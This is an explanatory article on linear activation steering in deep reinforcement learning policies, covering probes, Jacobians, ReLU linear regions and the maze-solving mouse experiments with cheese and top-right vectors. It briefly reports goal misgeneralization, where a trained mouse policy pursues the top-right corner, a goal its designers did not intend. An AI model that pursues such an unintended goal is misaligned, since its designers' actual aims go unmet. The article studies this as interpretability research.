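# Non-linear relations between hidden states and behaviour in deep reinforcement learning policies, and the limits of linear steering

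## Policies, hidden states and what linear steering does

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks to act by trial and error, for example to play a game, move a robot or cross a maze. The trained network is the agent's policy. It turns each observation into a set of internal numbers, called activations, and turns those into an action. Linear steering changes the agent's behaviour without retraining by adding a fixed vector to the activations at a chosen layer while the network runs. Most work on the method concerns language models. In reinforcement learning policies, some vectors change behaviour as intended, some work in one direction only, and some do nothing. This may be because the relation between activations and actions is not linear, or simply because the vector was a bad choice.

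### From an observation to an action

*Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to reinforcement learning defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to decide what to do. It distinguishes the state, a complete description of the world, from the observation, which may omit part of that description. The policy receives the observation and assigns a probability to each available action. The agent draws one action from those probabilities, the world changes, and the agent receives a new observation. This loop repeats, and one complete run from start to finish is called an episode.

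In a very small example, an agent is in a long corridor with one coin. Its observation is a single number d, the distance to the coin in squares, which is positive when the coin is to the right and negative when it is to the left. The policy is a network with one hidden layer of two units. The first unit multiplies d by 1, the second multiplies it by −1, and each passes its result through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The hidden layer's activations, also called the hidden state, are h = (2, 0) when the coin is two squares to the right and h = (0, 2) when it is two squares to the left.

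A final linear layer turns the activations into logits, one score for each action. Let the score for "right" be the first activation and the score for "left" the second. At d = 2 the logits are 2 and 0. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, which gives e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%, for "right". With two actions, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. If the agent moves right, the next observation is d = 1, the activations become (1, 0), and the probability of "right" falls to about 73%. A trained policy would be unlikely to become less certain near the coin, but these weights keep the arithmetic simple.

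The policies that researchers study have more layers and far more units, but those with discrete actions follow the same steps from input to action. When actions are continuous, such as the forces at a robot's joints, the network commonly outputs the mean of a normal distribution instead of logits, and the agent samples its action from that distribution.

### How training and architecture shape the activations

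The environment gives a reward at each step, and the total is called the return. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected return. Harvard's *Chapter 3 Policy Gradient Methods* describes policy gradient methods as optimising the policy's parameters directly with gradients. In outline, the agent plays some episodes, and the algorithm computes how the log-probability of each chosen action depends on every weight. It then adjusts the weights so that actions followed by a better return than expected become more probable. REINFORCE is the classical algorithm of this kind. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), now among the most widely used, also discourages updates that change the policy too much at once. Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that this training is end-to-end, meaning that one signal shapes both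 the layers that extract features from the observation and the layers that map features to actions. Since the reward depends only on behaviour, any internal arrangement that produces the right actions is good enough, even if it is hard to edit later.

The architecture determines what information the activations can contain. In a plain feed-forward policy, they depend only on the current observation. A convolutional policy, the usual choice for images, is also feed-forward, but each layer consists of channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers whose positions correspond roughly to positions in the image. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network with 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers at one intermediate point, or 32,768 activations. A steering vector applied there needs the same number of entries, and an experimenter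 can confine an edit to one position in the grid.

A recurrent policy carries part of its hidden state from one step to the next, so its activations can hold information that is missing from the current observation, such as what the agent saw earlier or a plan the network has partly worked out. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurrent network for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. The network has three recurrent layers and updates them three times before every move. Each layer carries a state of 8 × 8 × 32 numbers, laid out like the 8 × 8 board. An edit to a carried state can persist into later steps, but later updates can also overwrite it.

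### Linear probes

Researchers usually want to know what activations contain before changing them. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict some property from a layer's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name and compared probes to thermometers, because they measure the network without influencing it. The probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector and the weights W and offsets b are learned from labelled examples. For a yes-or-no property, this reduces to one weight vector w and one offset b, and the probe predicts "yes" when w·h + b is positive. In the corridor policy, a probe with w = (1, −1) and b = 0 detects whether the coin lies to the right, and w·h equals d exactly.

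A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Suppose the corridor policy had a third hidden unit that held the colour of the coin, with outgoing weights of zero. A probe would classify the colour perfectly, but changing that unit would never alter an action. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes the problem to training the probe separately from the original network, without using the network's own task. Neuroscientists call this mistake "decoding from the retina", an expression that *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) also uses. A good enough decoder could identify objects from retinal signals, but that would not mean that the retina recognises objects.

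Information can even reach the logits without changing the preferred action. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example in which Z is 0 or 1 and the two logits are 0 and Z − 2. Z can be read exactly from the second logit, but the first is always higher, so Z has no effect on a policy that always takes the top-scoring action. Many policies instead sample their actions. In that case, the probability of the second action is 12% when Z = 0 and 27% when Z = 1, so Z does affect behaviour over many draws.

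*Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a failed probe is poor evidence that information is absent, since another decoder might find it. A linear probe may fail because the information is encoded in a form that no linear classifier can extract.

### Adding a vector

Linear steering replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with

h ← h + αv

where v is a fixed vector and α, the steering strength, is a number that the experimenter sets. A negative α pushes the opposite way. The rest of the network then runs as usual on the altered activations. The maze policy of Mini and colleagues was an early case of steering with such vectors in reinforcement learning.

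The vector commonly comes from one of two places. The first is subtraction. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, build pairs of inputs to a language model that differ only in whether the answer shows the behaviour of interest. They record the activations at one layer for both members of each pair, subtract, and average:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(positive example) − h(negative example)]

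The result is a difference vector. An earlier method used a single pair; averaging over hundreds reduces noise, and keeping everything else in each pair constant cancels properties that the experimenter does not mean to change. In a game, a pair could be the same level with one item moved or removed. If every coin on the right were gold and every coin on the left silver, the vector would mix side with colour. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes vectors between opposite poles of a property (coin right against coin left) from vectors between presence and absence (coin against no coin). The two kinds can point in different directions.

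The other source of v is a probe's weight vector w. This can differ from a difference vector, which joins the centres of two clouds of activations, because w is perpendicular to the boundary that best separates them. Adding αw with a positive α always raises the probe's reading, since w·(h + αw) = w·h + α‖w‖², even when the network does not use the direction at all (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*). A higher reading is therefore not evidence that steering works. The relevant measure is the edit's causal effect, which is how often the change to the activations changes the action in the intended way.

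In the corridor, subtracting the activations for "coin two squares left" from those for "coin two squares right" gives v = (2, 0) − (0, 2) = (2, −2). The table shows the result of applying v when the coin is two squares to the left.

| Steering strength α | Activations after the edit | Logit gap, right minus left | Probability of "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 2) | −2 | 12% |
| 0.25 | (0.5, 1.5) | −1 | 27% |
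| 0.5 | (1, 1) | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | (4, −2) | 6 | 99.8% |

The logit gap grows in proportion to α, and the softmax turns this into an S-shaped probability curve that is flat at both ends. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models steering in language models the same way, as a shift that is linear in log-odds and therefore sigmoidal in probability. The table also contains activations that the network never produces without steering. A ReLU cannot output −2, and the two units can never both be positive, so even the small edit to (1, 1) is off-distribution. Being off-distribution causes no problems here because only a linear layer follows.

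Steering in reinforcement learning differs from changing a single answer because the agent moves after each edit. If α stays at 1 and the agent steps right, away from the coin, the probability of "right" is 73% at three squares from the coin, 50% at four and 27% at five. The vector always adds 4 to the logit gap, but the agent moves into states where its original preference for going left is stronger, so it ends up hovering about four squares from the coin. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) builds this feedback into its theory of robot policies that take images and a verbal instruction. It defines steering as linear at a given state if there is a vector for which increasing α never lowers the expected value of a physical quantity, such as the height of an object. That vector may differ from state to state, so requiring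 one fixed vector for a whole episode is a stricter condition.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual justification for steering with a vector is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. If this holds for a concept, projecting activations onto its direction measures the concept, and moving them along the same direction changes it. The method is attractive largely because it takes little computation. A difference vector needs only some runs of the network, and *From Weights to Activations* (2026) stresses that the intervention leaves the parameters untouched. One number sets how strong the effect should be, and flipping its sign reverses the effect.

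The hypothesis has a strong version, in which all features are directions, and a weak one, in which some are. Lee and colleagues object that counterexamples refute the strong version, while no counterexample can refute the weak one, because the feature in question may not be among the "some". They propose stating the claim for one model, layer, feature and set of inputs at a time. They also distinguish the formation of a representation, which concerns whether a linear map can recover the feature, from its use, which concerns whether changing the representation changes the output accordingly.

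Linear steering is theoretically guaranteed to have a consistent effect only at the last layer before the softmax, where the log-odds between two outputs are a linear function of the activations. Adding a fixed vector there shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every state, which is why the corridor policy behaved so well. Lee and colleagues caution against extending such results to intermediate layers, and in most policies a vector added earlier must still pass through ReLUs.

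### Two meanings of "non-linear"

"Non-linear" can describe how a policy stores information or how it turns that information into actions. A policy can have either property without the other.

An encoding is non-linear when no single direction in activation space represents the information. Suppose a policy stores the bearing of its goal as a point on a circle, with east at (1, 0), north at (0, 1) and west at (−1, 0), and computes the logit of each compass move as a weighted sum of those two numbers. The logits are linear in the activations, but no fixed vector produces a quarter turn to the left, because turning the goal from east to north requires adding (−1, 1) and turning it from north to west requires adding (−1, −1). Lee and colleagues list such circles, for days of the week and months of the year, among the known counterexamples to linear encoding in language models.

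A readout is non-linear when the response of the actions to an edit depends on the starting state and on the size of the edit. The softmax gives every policy a mild, predictable non-linearity of this kind, so it is better to measure the response in the logits. Suppose one activation h holds the nearness of an obstacle, and the logit for "jump" is ReLU(h − 3). Nearness is encoded linearly, and a linear probe recovers it perfectly, but adding 2 to h leaves the logit unchanged when h is 0 and raises it by 2 when h is 3.

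In the circle case, an experimenter needs a different vector for each starting point. In the obstacle case, the direction is right, but the problem is how far along it the state starts. A linear probe can indicate the first problem, but it cannot detect the second because it does not run the layers after the one it reads.

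## Why the same vector can push different states to different actions

As in the obstacle example, whether an edit changes the action depends on the later layers, and in most policies those layers respond differently to the same edit in different states.

### The first-order approximation

Let f be the function that the rest of the policy computes. It takes the activations h at the chosen layer and returns the logits. For a small edit,

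f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + αJ(h)v

J(h) is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each action and one column for each activation. Each entry is the rate at which one logit changes as one activation increases and the others stay fixed, so J(h)v is the rate at which each logit changes as the hidden state moves along v. In the corridor policy, each logit copies one activation, so J is the identity matrix at every hidden state and the approximation has no error.

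One vector can work for a whole episode if J(h)v favours the intended action in every state the agent visits and stays roughly constant between the original and edited hidden states. Either condition can fail when the network has several layers after the edit. Units in those layers switch on in some states and off in others, so an activation that raises the score for "right" in one room may have no effect on it in the next, or may lower it.

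Even within one state, J(h) gives the slopes only at h, and an edit large enough to change the action may reach a point where the slopes are different. In a smooth network, the second-order term in the expansion of logit i is (α²/2)vᵀHᵢv, where Hᵢ is the matrix of that logit's second derivatives. Doubling α doubles the first-order term but quadruples this one, so a linear prediction that is accurate at small α can be badly wrong at large α.

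Steering can also fail when units are off or saturated. A ReLU with a negative input has a slope of zero, so a small change to its input doesn't change its output. The slope of a tanh unit is 1 at an input of zero and falls toward zero on both sides, reaching about 0.01 at an input of 3. If every path from v to the action passes through such units, J(h)v is close to zero, although a larger edit might move the units out of these flat regions.

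Units that never switch on are probably a minor obstacle in ordinary policies. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks the dormant ratio, the share of a network's units that are inactive. This ratio rises in large critics, which estimate future reward, but the actors, which choose actions, deteriorate little. Agents with an unusual design can be much sparser. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Atari agents whose convolutional layers kept their random initial weights. In Pong, these agents used only 1 to 11 of the 64 units in the next layer, compared with 58 to 64 when the convolutional layers were trained as usual. An edit made before such a layer can reach the action through only a few units. Even in an ordinary network, a unit that is active on average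 can be off in the state where the experimenter applies the edit.

### How much the Jacobian varies in language models

The most direct evidence on how much J varies comes from language models, and it is mixed. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, begin with earlier findings that difference vectors of the kind that Panickssery and colleagues built push 30–50% of inputs the wrong way. They then measure how sharply a model's loss curves as the steering vector changes. The matrix of second derivatives that they use is

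H = α² E[JᵀSJ + Σⱼ (∂ℓ/∂zⱼ)∇²fⱼ]

where E is an average over inputs, ℓ is the loss, zⱼ is the score of output j and S is the curvature of the loss with respect to those scores. Only 1–5% of a difference vector's squared length lay along the directions of sharpest curvature. Steering with that part alone reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer, on 53–100% of inputs.

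Azizi and colleagues attribute the reversals to a Jacobian, J, that varies erratically between inputs. Their curvature measurement does not establish this, because the term JᵀSJ is large whenever J is large, even if J is the same for every input. A reversal on nearly 100% of inputs also looks more like a consistently wrong sign than erratic variation.

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares the Jacobians of individual layers across arbitrary inputs and reports substantial alignment between the output directions that each layer amplifies most. This makes a shared local model more plausible, but a given v could still have different effects in different states, because two matrices can amplify the same output directions for different inputs, and small differences can accumulate over many layers.

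Methods that use the Jacobian J also differ in how often they compute it. *Activation Flow* (2026) recomputes J at every point along the edit. *FishBack* (2026) steers in 30 steps using J from the starting point, because recomputing it at each step took about 30 times as much computation and was less accurate. The inaccuracy came from noise in the estimate of J, so the result doesn't show that J is constant, only that reusing the initial J can be more accurate than recomputing it with noise.

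### Why a ReLU policy is piecewise linear

In a ReLU network it is possible to say exactly where the approximation breaks. For a given observation, each unit is either on or off, depending on whether its own input is positive. While that pattern of on and off units stays the same, the layers multiply out to a single matrix and a single offset:

f(x) = Wᵣx + bᵣ for every input x in region r

The matrix Wᵣ is the product of the layers' weight matrices with the columns for inactive units set to zero. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) defines such a region as a maximal connected set with a non-empty interior on which the network is affine, meaning linear apart from a constant offset. Researchers usually call it a linear region. The whole function is piecewise linear, made of flat pieces that meet at creases. J is constant on each piece and can jump at a crease.

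A controller can therefore follow different rules in different situations. *End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026) trains a policy equivalent to a ReLU network with one hidden layer to swing up a pole on a moving cart. The policy receives the position and velocity of the cart and of the pole, and outputs a horizontal force. Within each region of the state space, the force is an affine function of these four inputs, but the function changes between regions. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) treats such regions as natural places to fit local rules for keeping a walking robot stable.

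The part of a ReLU policy that follows an edit is piecewise linear too, with h in place of the observation. Adding αv moves the activations along a straight segment, and the exact effect is

f(h + αv) − f(h) = α Σᵣ tᵣJᵣv

where tᵣ is the fraction of the segment that lies in region r and Jᵣ is the Jacobian there. The first-order approximation uses the starting region's Jacobian for the whole segment. It is exact as long as the segment stays inside that region, and the starting Jacobian contains no information about the slopes beyond the first crease.

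Choosing the top-scoring action also adds a threshold. If "left" scores 1.5 higher than "right", an edit that raises "right" by 1.4 relative to "left" has no effect on the action, but raising it by 1.6 switches the action to "right". If the agent sampled its actions instead, the probability of choosing "right" would rise gradually with the size of the edit. With more than two actions, the edit also has to raise the intended action's score above all the others, and it may raise their scores too.

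### A worked example with one activation

Suppose an agent walks along a passage with an opening on its right, and a single activation h holds the distance it has covered. It should turn right beside the opening and keep left everywhere else. The logit of "left" is 0, and the logit of "right" is

ReLU(h − 1) − 2·ReLU(h − 3) − 0.5

This is an ordinary small network with two ReLU units after h. Below h = 1, both units are off and the slope is 0. Between 1 and 3, only the first is on and the slope is 1. Above 3, both are on and the slope is 1 − 2 = −1. The agent therefore prefers "right" only when h lies between 1.5 and 4.5.

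| Starting h | Amount added | h after the edit | Logit of "right" | Probability of "right" | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 | left |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 | 0.38 | left |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.82 | right |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | −0.5 | 0.38 | left |

From h = 0, adding 2 gives (2 − 1) − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent switches to "right". Adding 5 gives (5 − 1) − 2(5 − 3) − 0.5 = −0.5, the same value as at h = 0, so the agent returns to its original action. Between h = 0 and h = 5, the value stays constant for one unit, rises with slope 1 for two units and falls with slope −1 for two units, so the net change is zero. Increasing the strength further makes "right" less likely, and at h = 10 its probability is 0.4%. This is one reason to set the strength by action KL, which measures how far an edit moves the action probabilities, instead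 of by the length of the vector.

From h = 3, the same edit of 2 turns a preference for "right" into a preference for "left". In both states, the vector makes the agent act as if it were two squares further on. An agent at the start of the passage then acts as if it were level with the opening, while an agent in the middle of the opening acts as if it had already passed it. An experimenter who named the vector "go right" after a test at h = 0 would have misnamed it. If a policy encoded its goal by the size of an activation, overshooting could amount to choosing a different goal.

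At h = 0 the gradient is zero, so a first-order estimate predicts that no edit of any size will change the logit. Adding 2 would be enough, but a method that uses only that state's gradient would miss this. Trying several strengths would reveal it. The state h = 3 lies on a crease. Deep learning software commonly treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as zero, which gives a gradient of 1 here. The predicted logit after adding 2 is then 3.5, but the true value is −0.5.

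Averaging over many states can hide these effects. If the agent's states were spread evenly between h = 0 and h = 5, it would prefer "right" in 60% of them. Adding 2 to h in every state would change the preferred action in 70% of states, from left to right in 30% and from right to left in 40%. Because these changes mostly cancel out, the agent would still prefer "right" in 50% of states, which looks like a weak effect in the wrong direction.

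Setting h to 3, instead of adding to it, would produce "right" from every starting state. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, did something close to this in recurrent agents trained with PPO. Each agent had to stop in a reward zone on a track. On half of the trials no signal marked the zone, so the agent had to work out its location from its speed. The first two principal components of the hidden state, the directions along which activity varies most, encoded this location. The agent never stopped when Hawes and Nolan clamped both components at values for places far from the zone, but it stopped all along the track when they used values for the zone or just before it. The encoded location therefore controls stopping, but only a limited range of values makes the agent stop, much as with h in the passage.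 Clamping removes the dependence on the starting state, so the experiment does not show how well adding a fixed vector would have worked.

### Counts of linear regions in trained policies

A fixed vector would have fewer chances to fail in a policy whose usual path crosses few linear regions. The main measurement of this in reinforcement learning is an early one by Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train ReLU policies on four simulated locomotion tasks (HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer). They tested 18 network shapes, with 32 to 192 hidden units in one to four layers, and used five random seeds for each. To count regions, they joined successive observations in an episode with straight lines and found every point where a unit switched on or off. They then divided the number of crossings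 by the number of units and the path length to get a density.

Training only modestly increased the density of regions where the agent spends its time, even though more regions allow more detailed control. Along a fixed path taken from the finished policy, the number of region crossings rose by about 50% during training. The density on that path was in the same range as on paths produced by random actions. Larger networks had more regions, roughly in proportion to their number of units, and depth added only a little.

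Cohan and colleagues repeated the count with another training algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), and on LunarLander, a task without the repeating movements of locomotion. In both cases density rose gradually later in training, though with SAC it started high and first dropped sharply. Networks trained to imitate the PPO policies reached similar returns with far fewer crossings and no general rise in density. They also started from a different weight initialisation, so the cause of these differences is unclear, but policies that perform about equally well can evidently have quite different regions.

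The study did not edit any activations, and its region counts cannot be converted into a failure rate for steering. It counted regions of the observation space, whereas a steering vector acts on a hidden layer. The edit can cross only boundaries created by units after that layer, so an edit to the last hidden layer crosses none. The counts also do not measure how much the slopes change at each boundary, and a hundred crossings with tiny changes would disrupt steering less than one crossing that reverses the sign of J(h)v.

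Later studies of linear regions examine other networks. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites evidence that in supervised networks the number of regions near the training data drops late in training. *Learning Transferable Policies from Action-free Time Series Through Dynamical Embeddings* (2026) examines which linear regions a trained controller visits in a learned model of the environment, not in the policy. No one appears to have counted the regions in the activation space of a reinforcement learning policy, where steering takes place.

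### Weak correlations and damaging ablations

Other early work looked at individual units. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, trained a policy with 400 ReLU units in its first hidden layer and 300 in its second on three tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, and balancing a pole that starts upright. They measured how each unit's activation correlated with the action over an episode. They then ablated blocks of neighbouring units, covering 5% to 90% of a layer, by holding their activations at zero.

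In the cart-pole swing-up task, most units of the intact policy correlated only weakly with the action. Yet removing certain groups of 20 units, 5% of the first layer, made the agent fail, while removing most other groups of that size made little difference. The pattern depended on the task. The balancing agent generally tolerated losing up to half of its first layer, and in the pendulum task stronger correlations were associated with higher returns. Some ablations improved performance.

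When the readout is non-linear, a unit can correlate weakly with an action even though ablating it damages behaviour. In the passage example, if h is spread evenly between 1 and 5, its correlation with the logit of "right" is zero, because the logit rises and falls symmetrically around 3. Yet h alone determines the action, and holding it at zero would make the agent always keep left. A linear readout can also combine weak correlations with damaging ablations. If an action depends on the sum of 400 units, each may correlate weakly with it, but removing a block of them can still shift the sum enough to change the action. Meyes and colleagues did not test which explanation applies, and they caution that results from a single agent may not generalise.

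Norton gives a later and more extreme example from a Pong agent with only three active units in one layer. One unit barely distinguished between the agent's actions. Its Fisher ratio, which compares the differences between action groups with the spread within them, was 0.014, while the other two units scored 0.724 and 0.801. Removing it still cut the average reward from +19.4 to +7.4. Norton attributes this to the unit encoding the value of the state (its expected future reward), which PPO estimates from the same layers as the policy. This cannot be the whole explanation, because PPO uses the value estimate only during training. Removing the unit must have changed the action scores, perhaps because the unit affects how the network responds to the other two. The example comes from one random seed and an architecture with fixed random features, so it shows that such a unit can exist but not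 how common it is.

Plots of the hidden layer are even weaker evidence. McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (*Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, 2021) trained policies to pick up an object with a simulated robot gripper, using either camera images or a compressed code from a separately trained network as input. They recorded a 64-unit layer during three successful episodes and projected it onto three principal components. In trained policies, states with similar rewards lay close together. The same pattern appeared in an untrained policy that received the compressed code, so it came from the input rather than from learning to act. An image-based policy that never learned its task mapped every observation to the same point, so any difference vector between its hidden states would be zero.

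*Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (2024) also analyses a 64-unit layer, by grouping the paths that a mountain-car policy follows from 100 starting states. Like the gripper study, it describes activations without changing them, so it cannot show whether moving the activations from one group to another would produce the second group's behaviour.

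Plots that keep only the largest components can also miss activity that affects behaviour. In one of Hawes and Nolan's track agents, the sixth principal component accounted for 4.1% of the variance, but clamping it cut performance by 93% when the location signal was absent. Activity stayed within its normal range, so pushing the network off-distribution does not explain the drop. Hawes and Nolan could also change where the agent stopped by manipulating fewer than 2% of the units, if they chose the units by their measured effect on behaviour. They needed larger groups when they chose units by their contribution to the main components.

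## What vectors and single edits did in a maze-solving policy

Mini and colleagues overwrote single activations in their maze policy, copied activations from one maze into another, and added or subtracted difference vectors. All three edits changed where the agent went but gave only partial control. Each of the two difference vectors had an effect either when added or when subtracted, but not both.

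### A policy with two destinations

Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the policy for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which studies agents that competently pursue a goal their designers did not intend. A mouse starts at the bottom left of a maze and earns a reward when it reaches the cheese. During training, the cheese always appeared somewhere in the top-right corner. Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen such policies with corner regions of different sizes, and Mini and colleagues mainly studied the one with a 5 × 5 region. That policy has 3.5 million parameters and sees the whole maze as an image.

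When the cheese is not in the top-right corner, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the corner, and occasionally to neither. The mazes have no loops, so many have a single junction, the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. In about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression predicted whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy, using the distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both along the maze path and in a straight line.

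The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the mouse's behaviour even when the walking distance was the same, although a mouse that only maximised reward would ignore it. The cheese therefore influences the unedited network's actions more in some mazes than in others.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and visually inspected the 128 channels about halfway through the network. In 11 of them, a patch of positive activations moved with the cheese. In channel 55, which they used most, they estimated that activations were usually about 0.6 at the cheese and slightly negative elsewhere.

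To test whether these 11 channels affect behaviour through the cheese's location, the researchers ran the policy on one maze but replaced the channels' values with those from a second maze. If the channels carry only the location, the policy should act as if the cheese were where it is in the second maze, and its behaviour should not change when the cheese is in the same place in both.

Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' values changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched. The changes with matching locations mean that the channels also carry something other than the cheese location. The 40% is harder to interpret because two different locations can require the same action, so even a perfect replacement would not always change it.

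A second version of the test gave weaker results. The action probabilities, averaged over every square of 30 mazes, changed by 1.26% when the cheese locations differed and 0.88% when they matched. Replacing 11 other randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. The gap was smaller than Mini and colleagues would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's location. They note that this average can hide large changes at a few important squares, and that they may have picked channels with an unusually strong influence on the actions.

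### Moving the goal with one activation

The simplest edit set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position corresponding to a chosen square, and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often walked toward that square and ignored the real cheese. Activations away from the cheese are close to zero, so overwriting one of them is almost the same as adding a vector with a single non-zero entry. The edit was therefore in effect linear steering, with a different vector for each target square.

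To measure the result, Mini and colleagues took the cheese out of the maze and calculated a path probability for each target square:

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

Here π₁ to πₜ are the probabilities the policy assigns to the correct action at each of the t steps on the shortest path to the target. The root makes P an average probability per step, so long and short paths are comparable. In 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average P of 0.647 over all target squares. Setting one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0 raised this to 0.695.

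These figures can give an exaggerated impression of success. If the mouse took each correct step with probability 0.647, it would follow a ten-step path without a mistake only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% of the time if the probability were 0.695. It could still arrive after a detour, but P does not include such routes.

Editing increased the path probability at every distance from the mouse's usual route to the top-right corner, but targets far from that route remained hard to reach. In a discussion of the results, one team member guessed that such edits would send the mouse to the top left of the largest mazes about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time, but had not calculated the rates.

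Putting real cheese on the target square gave stronger control than either edit. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the 11 channels. That is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it, because some of the shortfall could come from the edit being crude. The edit changes one number per channel, whereas real cheese produces a patch of activations with a natural shape and strength in each channel.

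### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The cheese vector is the network's activations for a maze with cheese minus its activations for the same maze without cheese, with the mouse on its starting square in both. Mini and colleagues applied this vector at every step as the mouse moved.

In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector (α = −1) reduced the mouse's median probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03, according to Mini and colleagues. A random vector with entries of similar size made the policy incoherent instead, so disturbance alone does not explain the effect. Adding the vector (α = +1) did not change the probability of heading for the cheese, and changing the strength of either edit made little difference.

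Turner, who supervised the study, built the top-right vector after the team noticed that the mouse is more attracted to the corner when a path leads all the way there. He opened such a path in the maze and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. (The formula in the paper's main text has the opposite sign, but the appendix and Turner's own account both give this order.) Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. Turner wrote that he did not know why.

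He also varied the strength in one large maze. The effect was slight at 0.5 and strong at 1. At 5 and 10 the main change was still that the mouse went up instead of down in the right-most column, and at 20 the policy favoured moving down or left almost everywhere. Attraction to the corner therefore did not grow in proportion to the strength, and it eventually reversed.

A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese lay within about two tiles of its position in the first, a limit that Mini and colleagues judged from plots. The vector evidently represents cheese at a particular place rather than cheese in general, so an experimenter needs to know where the cheese is to suppress cheese-seeking with it. With the cheese elsewhere, the vector would fail even if the rest of the network were perfectly linear.

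The top-right vector transferred more widely, perhaps because the corner is in the same place in all mazes of the same size. When Turner added a top-right vector from a small maze in a large maze, the mouse went to the middle of the large maze. Smaller mazes sit inside a border of walls that fills the rest of the image, so their top-right corner is nearer to the middle. This suggests the top-right vector is tied to a position too.

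When Mini and colleagues added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, the mouse both ignored the cheese and went to the corner. This surprised them, because they had thought the two edits might interfere. Their evidence is again a set of plots, and they claim only that the vectors sometimes combine this way.

### Why each vector works in one direction

The best-supported explanation for the successful edits is that they reproduce activations from a maze that could exist. When the mouse is on the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector from the activations with cheese leaves exactly the activations without cheese. Once the mouse moves, the subtraction may no longer produce an exact match, which is why Mini and colleagues did not consider the result trivial.

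However, the architecture limits where the subtraction can introduce errors. A convolutional layer combines only neighbouring positions, so at this depth cheese in the middle of the image can affect at most 100 of the 256 positions in a channel. At any position that the cheese can affect but the mouse cannot, the subtraction still gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. Errors can arise only at positions that both the cheese and the mouse can affect, whether from the mouse's starting square or its current one.

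The behaviour fits this account. In two of the mazes that Mini and colleagues plotted, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese. It did not in a third maze, which was only 5 × 5, so the mouse was never far from the cheese. The same reasoning explains why the two vectors can combine, since they mostly change different parts of the grid when the cheese is far from the corner.

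The four edits then fall into a pattern:

| Edit | Maze that the edited activations resemble | Effect on the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | The same maze without cheese | Mostly ignores the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | None: the cheese signal is doubled | No change |
| Add the top-right vector | The same maze with a path to the corner | Goes to the corner more often |
| Subtract the top-right vector | None: a missing path is removed again | No change |

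The two edits that worked move the activations to a state the network produces in normal operation, while the two that failed move them the same distance in the opposite direction, to a state no maze would produce. Being off-distribution does not by itself explain the failures, since the single activation of +5.5 was also far outside the normal range but worked.

This may be because the later layers already respond fully to the cheese signal at its usual strength, and units that detect a path to the corner are already off when there is no path. The effect also levels off in Turner's test of different strengths.

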